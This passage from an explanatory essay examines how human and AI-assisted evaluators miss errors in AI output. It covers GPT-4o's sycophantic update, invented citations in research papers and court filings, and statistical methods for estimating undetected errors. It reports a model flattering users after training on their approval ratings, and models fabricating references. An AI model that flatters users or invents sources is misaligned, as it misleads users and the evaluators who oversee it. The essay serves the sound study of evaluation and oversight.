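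OpenAI explained the failure twice within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't discuss the checks before release. The second account, published on 2 May, describes those checks in detail. Tests on prepared sets of prompts generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

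The early sign was that expert testers and ordinary users disagreed about the update. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive and the testers could offer only a subjective impression. It later called this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's A/B tests also use those ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and it will look like an improvement in a test that uses the same ratings. The expert testers judged by a different standard, so they had a better chance of noticing the problem.

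Still, the testers' warning is easier to appreciate in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and neither account mentions how often testers had doubts about the others. If they had doubts about every update, their reaction to this one carried little information.

The testers noticed that something about the model had changed, so the problem was mainly that OpenAI didn't give their judgment proper weight. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It has since promised to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

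OpenAI probably found the problem quickly because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and flattery can be obvious in a single reply. A model that gradually encouraged people to depend on it could take much longer to detect, especially if users remained satisfied.

Withdrawing the update didn't end the broader tendency. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer-reviewed, of how 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 responded to old test prompts. Newer models were more likely to approve of users' preferences.

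### Invented citations in research papers

Citations are easier to check than a chatbot's tone because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and the names of real researchers, and peer reviewers have missed some of them.

In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for detecting invented citations, reported on its scan of 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. According to its board, the conference had told reviewers to flag such citations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences,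 accepted research papers*).

Six months later, a different tool produced a much higher estimate. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, counting both works that don't exist and real works with substantially wrong author lists. Peer review of these papers was long over, so the higher figure reflects how the researchers searched and what they counted.

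Whether an error is an escape also depends on what counts as release. The Association for Computational Linguistics found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that its 2026 conference had already accepted. The errors had escaped peer review, but an automated system flagged possible problems during the final checks before publication, and senior organisers confirmed them.

Earlier conferences in the same field had published papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three conference series in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one. Half came from the most recent conference.

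Reviewers usually can't spot a well-made fake reference by reading it, but they can search for its title. They therefore missed most of these errors through lack of effort rather than lack of ability. Some were obvious, such as references that gave the authors as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe".

Individual reviewers weren't necessarily lazy. If looking up a reference takes a minute, a paper with 50 references takes 50 minutes, and a reviewer may reasonably spend that time on the experiments instead. NeurIPS also received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, up from 12,343 in 2023. A program is better suited to checking references. Russinovich and colleagues' tool cost about $0.04 per paper in one large scan, so checking every 2025 submission at that price would have cost less than $900.

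Some reviewers do appear to skip part of the work, though. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICML, another leading AI conference, rejected 497 submissions in 2026 because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. The organisers can't assume that every review reflects a person's careful reading.

An invented reference shows that nobody checked that reference properly. It is much weaker evidence that the reviewers would miss a flaw in the experiments, which they may have examined closely. The error also doesn't show that the rest of the paper is wrong. The NeurIPS board pointed out that an author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes a debate over whether conferences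 should retract papers with invented references or let authors correct them.

### Is the problem growing?

Researchers can avoid the delay in the escape rate by checking old and new papers at the same time with the same tool. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports the results of one such check, which a team led by Columbia University ran on 500,000 papers from physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science.

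| Publication date | Papers with a suspicious reference, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 15.4 |
| January to March 2026 | 23.0 |

The tool compared titles in 21.6 million references with the records for their digital identifiers (DOIs) and flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were invented. Their check measured how often the tool raised a false alarm, but not how many invented references it missed. The tool also couldn't check references without a DOI.

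The increase is probably real, since false alarms would have to have become much more common to explain it on their own. However, over a third of the references were in just 27 papers, the only ones with five or more.

A separate Columbia study of medical and life sciences papers found an even steeper rise. The share of papers containing invented references went from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

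An analysis described by UA.News found that the newest models almost never invent references. Maxim Topaz, who led the study of 500,000 papers, suggests that invented references have probably become more common in papers since 2023 because more people are using language models, including older ones. Papers written with older models can also be published well after newer models have stopped making the same errors.

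### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers who sign a court filing are responsible for its citations. The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database maintained by Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged.

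*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database of these hallucinations contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly count appeared to fall during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117, with more than five weeks left. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

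That is plausible, but decisions can take months to enter the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 on 29 December 2025. The later total includes 1,390 cases from 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, the total up to the end of 2025 has since grown by about a third. Similar growth would raise the figure for the third quarter of 2026 from 376 to about 500, above the current figure for the first quarter. The first-quarter figure may also grow, but there have been six more months to add cases from that quarter.

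Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database in October 2026, of which 587 involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most of the rest involved people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) covers 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents and classifies 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors.

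Lawyers can look up a case by name, so when they cite an invented one, it is almost always for lack of effort. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York court found that 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. The lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that he kept filing false citations after the court had warned him. The court entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

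Other errors take more skill to recognise. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 20% false quotations and 26% misrepresentations of real cases. A lawyer can detect a false quotation by searching the decision for the words, but has to read and understand the decision to detect a misrepresentation. Some misrepresentations may therefore have been missed because the lawyer lacked the ability to recognise them.

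Errors sometimes get past judges and arbitrators too, even though their jobs include checking the law. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. The following month, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where, according to Charlotin, both the prosecutor and the judge had used invented case law.

### Defects in code that passed review

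People also approve human-written code that later fails, so defects in AI-written code are weak evidence of unreliable review unless they are compared with defects in human-written code. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-authored changes were not followed by extra bug fixes. This is mildly reassuring, but bug fixes reveal only defects that somebody has found.

Differences in the age of the code can distort comparisons of defects found after release. Suppose 4% of AI-written changes and 4% of human-written ones contain a defect, and developers find half of the remaining defects every six months. They will have found defects in 2% of the changes after six months and in 3.5% after 18 months. If the human-written changes are mostly older, the AI-written ones will look safer even though they are equally faulty.

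Researchers should follow AI-written and human-written changes for the same length of time and match them for size and difficulty, because developers may give AI the easier work. They also need to know whether anyone read each change. If a reviewer approved code without reading it, a defect found later doesn't show that the reviewer was unable to recognise it. Researchers would learn more by showing the reviewer the faulty code again, without pointing out the defect, and allowing enough time to examine it.

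### What an escaped error can establish

An error found after release proves that at least one check failed, and investigators can often work out which one. In the *Flycatcher* case, the missing step was looking up the citations. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could point to two failures: it had no test for sycophancy, and it overruled its testers. Findings like these suggest specific fixes, which can't be worked out from an overall error rate.

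But a count of escaped errors isn't enough to tell how often evaluation currently fails, because the count also depends on the total number of outputs. If people release 100,000 outputs one year and one in 1,000 contains an error, 100 errors escape. If they release 400,000 the next year and the rate falls to one in 2,000, 200 escape, so the count doubles even though the error rate has halved. For court filings, nobody knows how many people used AI without a court noticing, so even a complete list of decisions wouldn't give an error rate.

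The errors that people find are also not a random sample of those that escape review. Invented citations are prominent partly because anyone can check whether a source exists, and in court the opposing side has a strong reason to look. As in the audits of answer keys, people are therefore more likely to find careless errors than ones that no reviewer can recognise.

### Errors that never surface

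After release, people discover an error only if they see its consequences, realise that something went wrong and trace it to the output. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client. If a brief leaves out the client's best argument, the other side has no reason to mention it. The client may lose without learning that a better argument existed, and the lawyer may conclude that the case was weak.

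Some errors can go unnoticed long after release. A person who turns down a job on a chatbot's suggestion never sees how the job would have gone, so they may rate bad advice highly for years. Insecure code can work normally until someone attacks it, and a company that doesn't detect the attack still won't count the defect.

The escape rate also leaves out correct outputs that evaluators reject. If reviewers reject a valid proof because they can't follow it, nobody uses the proof, so later use can't reveal their mistake. Evaluators could let no errors escape by rejecting every output, so a developer who rewards them for a low escape rate gives them a reason to reject anything they find difficult.

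## How can evaluators be tested before their errors escape?

An organisation can estimate how many errors its evaluators miss without waiting for users to find them. It can plant errors and count how many the evaluators catch, compare the errors that independent reviewers find, or have someone recheck a sample of the outputs more carefully.

### Planting known errors

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the use of planted, or seeded, errors in software engineering to a 1972 report by Mills.

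Suppose a developer plants 20 errors in a long report written by an AI model. Reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%, and also find 30 errors that the model made. If they catch both kinds at the same rate, then:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught = 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

About 20 real errors would still be in the report. This estimate is rough because 20 planted errors is a small sample. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would put the total number of real errors between 37 and 83. The developer should also include some material known to be sound, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted error.

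The estimate is too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. Briand and colleagues cite a textbook by Musa and colleagues, who argued that planted errors are usually easier to find in software. If reviewers find 30 real errors, and they catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the report contains 100 real errors and 70 remain.

### Medical reviewers and airport screeners

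Even experienced reviewers can miss most planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three research papers, then sent the papers to 607 peer reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing at least two-thirds of the major errors in each.

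Some reviewers received training between papers, but it made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined research on peer reviewers and also concluded that training may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

These averages may understate how many errors the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other errors. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed a serious flaw, the biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

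Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds stored images of guns, bombs and knives to X-rays of real baggage. Screeners then learn whether they spotted each one. At many airports, EU rules require those who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. At the airport studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats.

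That figure is hard to interpret because some of the images look fake. In one test, 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. If screeners always caught the unrealistic threats, their miss rate on realistic ones would be about 18% instead of 12%. The true figure is probably in between, because the raters knew that every image contained a projected threat and had time to look for flaws.

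Planting errors can also change how well people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Airports project fake threats into baggage scans partly to counter this effect. But if an organisation plants errors to measure its evaluators, their catch rate may fall once the planting stops. The effect could matter more as AI systems improve and their real errors become rarer.

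### Bugs planted in AI-written code

OpenAI used planted errors to test people who review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

Other contractors then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard.

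The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than bugs that ChatGPT had written itself. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the ChatGPT mistakes that were hardest to catch. It therefore doesn't fully answer the objection that planted errors are too easy.

Planted bugs also differed in kind from natural ones. One version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, learned not to report types of error that were rare among them. Human reviewers who receive regular feedback on planted errors might narrow their attention in the same way.

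A developer can test reviewers on the model's own mistakes. OpenAI did this with hard programming problems, asking ChatGPT for many solutions and using automatic tests to find one that worked and one that didn't. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running the code, and their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. This method produces natural errors, but only on tasks where a test or a known correct answer can identify them.

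An advantage of planting errors over using natural ones is that making a subtle mistake is easier than finding one. Someone who changes a sign on page 90 of a proof knows it is wrong even if no reviewer could have found it. Planted errors can therefore show that material is too hard for its reviewers, even when no better reviewer is available. However, people can only plant mistakes they can think of, and they must remember to remove them before anyone uses the material.

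### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture and recapture, can also estimate how many errors reviewers have missed.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15 independently, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If they also found half of all the errors, then their 15 must be half of 30:

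estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain unseen. This calculation doesn't require planted errors or gold labels.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992, and Briand and colleagues credit Eick and colleagues with the first application. Eick's team had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors' intuitions matched the estimates, but inspectors who had all missed the same defects would also find a low estimate plausible.

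The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In this invented example, two reviewers examine a document with 40 errors.

| | Equally hard errors | 20 easy and 20 hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each reviewer finds an error | 50% | 90% if easy, 10% if hard |
| Errors each reviewer finds | 20 | 20 |
| Errors both reviewers find | 10 | 16.4 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 24.4 |
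| Estimated unseen errors | 10 | 0.8 |
| Actual unseen errors | 10 | 16.4 |

When some errors are easy to find and others hard, both reviewers find mostly the easy ones. Their lists then overlap so much that the review appears almost complete. Errors that neither reviewer can recognise have no effect on the estimate. If the document in the first example contained 15 more of these, the reviewers would still find 20 and 15 errors with 10 in common, so the estimate would still be 30 even though the document contained 45 errors.

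The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on calculations and the other on citations, they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly every error. False alarms also raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the first example also reported five errors that weren't real, and none of these matched, the estimate would rise to 25 × 20 ÷ 10 = 50. Somebody therefore has to check the reported errors before using the formula.

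Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA. The inspectors read program specifications containing defects the researchers already knew about, such as 29 in the specification for a cash machine. Most estimates were too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions accounted for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%.

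The true error may have been larger for some documents, because the researchers knew only about defects that surfaced later in development. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also conclude in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the basic method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and they propose a correction based on experience.

### Judging a sample again

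An organisation can also check evaluators' verdicts by having a random sample of the outputs judged again by people with more time, more expertise or help from an AI system. These people shouldn't see the original verdicts. The organisation then counts how many verdicts change.

Suppose evaluators accept 900 outputs, and specialists re-examine 100 of them and reject eight. About 72 of the 900 are probably faulty, though with a sample this small the number could plausibly be from 32 to 136. The specialists should also re-examine some rejected outputs to find correct ones that the evaluators turned down.

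Some verdicts will change just because evaluators are inconsistent. To measure this, the organisation can have other people judge part of the sample under the original conditions. In the OpenAI study, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, and contractors reviewed the answers it criticised. In 24% of these cases, they said the criticism had revealed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. For comparison, a second contractor separately judged answers that another had rated flawless, and gave only 6% of them a similarly poor rating.

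The 24% and 6% aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If CriticGPT had criticised half of all the answers, 24% of those would be 12% of the total. The contractors also saw the criticism before giving their verdict, so some of them might have marked down good answers because of it.

Specialists' time is the main expense. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) mentions that labelling by expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. At that rate, re-examining 100 outputs for an hour each would cost $50,000.

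Unell and colleagues propose a way to choose a more informative sample when checking whether an AI judge agrees with people. Several other models score all the items. A program then draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across all the items. People label only that sample. In tests on 15 datasets, this reduced the number of human labels needed by 32.5% compared with an ordinary random sample.

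The method might also help organisations choose which human verdicts to recheck, but Unell and colleagues didn't test that. They treated human scores as correct, which an organisation can't do if it doubts its evaluators.

### When AI assistance helps and when it misleads

AI assistance costs less than specialists, but changing evaluators' verdicts is only useful if the new verdicts are more often right. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used planted errors to test this in an early experiment. People looked for faults in summaries, and some could also see up to eight criticisms written by a model.

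| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The first two rows show only that people became more critical. The last two come from summaries that other people wrote to be misleading, knowing where the flaw was. These rows are better evidence that the assistance helped, since people found more planted flaws without reporting a noticeably larger share of false ones. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

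People using CriticGPT also wrote more thorough criticisms of code than people working alone, but they reported more trivial or imaginary bugs. CriticGPT didn't significantly help contractors pick the working solution to the hard programming problems. The researchers suspected this was because they had used much more computing to find those solutions than to criticise them.

AI assistance can also make people less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters.

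Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these 280 sentences. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when its verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than those without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

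Raters who saw only search results and quotations from sources did better overall. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% without help. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the evidence did not make raters less accurate when the fact-checker was wrong.

This advantage disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, and seeing the evidence no longer helped on the difficult ones. Seeing the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. An organisation that finds a helpful form of assistance therefore needs to keep testing it.

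Jain and colleagues also tried accepting the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sending only the other 280 sentences to people. This method was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence. Some of the two-point gain may come from practice, because many of the raters who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds.

This arrangement also leaves many errors unexamined. The fact-checker's accuracy figures imply about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in sentences that people would never see because the fact-checker was confident about its verdicts. An organisation that uses an AI system's confidence to decide what people recheck should therefore also have them recheck a random sample of the confident verdicts.

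### Comparing the three methods

Suppose a report contains 60 errors, including 30 that are easy to find, 20 that are hard to find, and 10 that nobody can recognise. Ordinary reviewers each find 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. A specialist with a full day would find all 50 of the easy and hard errors.

| Method | Estimated errors |
|---|---|
| Plant easy errors and use one reviewer's catch rate | 33 |
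| Compare two reviewers' findings | 35 |
| Have a specialist review the report again | 50 |
| Actual number | 60 |

All three estimates are too low. Planting errors would give an accurate estimate if the planted errors varied in difficulty as much as the real ones, but to match them the developer would need to know how many real errors are hard to find.

The methods also differ in cost and in what they need.

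| | Main cost | What may run out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Preparing realistic mistakes | Known errors that resemble the model's own | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
| Capture and recapture | Several full reviews of the same material | Reviewers who work independently and have different blind spots | Errors that all the reviewers tend to overlook |
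| Judging a sample again | Time from specialists or a reliable AI assistant | Someone who judges better than the original evaluators | Errors that also fool the better judge, and rare errors outside the sample |

Planting errors probably takes the least work to repeat, since an organisation can reuse the same errors with new reviewers until people start to recognise them. Capture-recapture suits long outputs with many separate errors, such as a large program, but is of little use for a short answer that is either right or wrong. Judging a sample again works for both kinds of output, but it becomes less informative as AI systems approach the level of the best available judge.

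Organisations can use planted errors to check the other two methods. Suppose a developer plants 20 errors before two reviewers begin. One reviewer finds 12 of them and the other finds 10, with nine in common. Capture and recapture would give an estimate of 12 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 13 planted errors. The true number is 20, so the estimate for real errors is probably too low as well. The developer could also plant errors in a sample that specialists will re-examine, then count how many the specialists miss.
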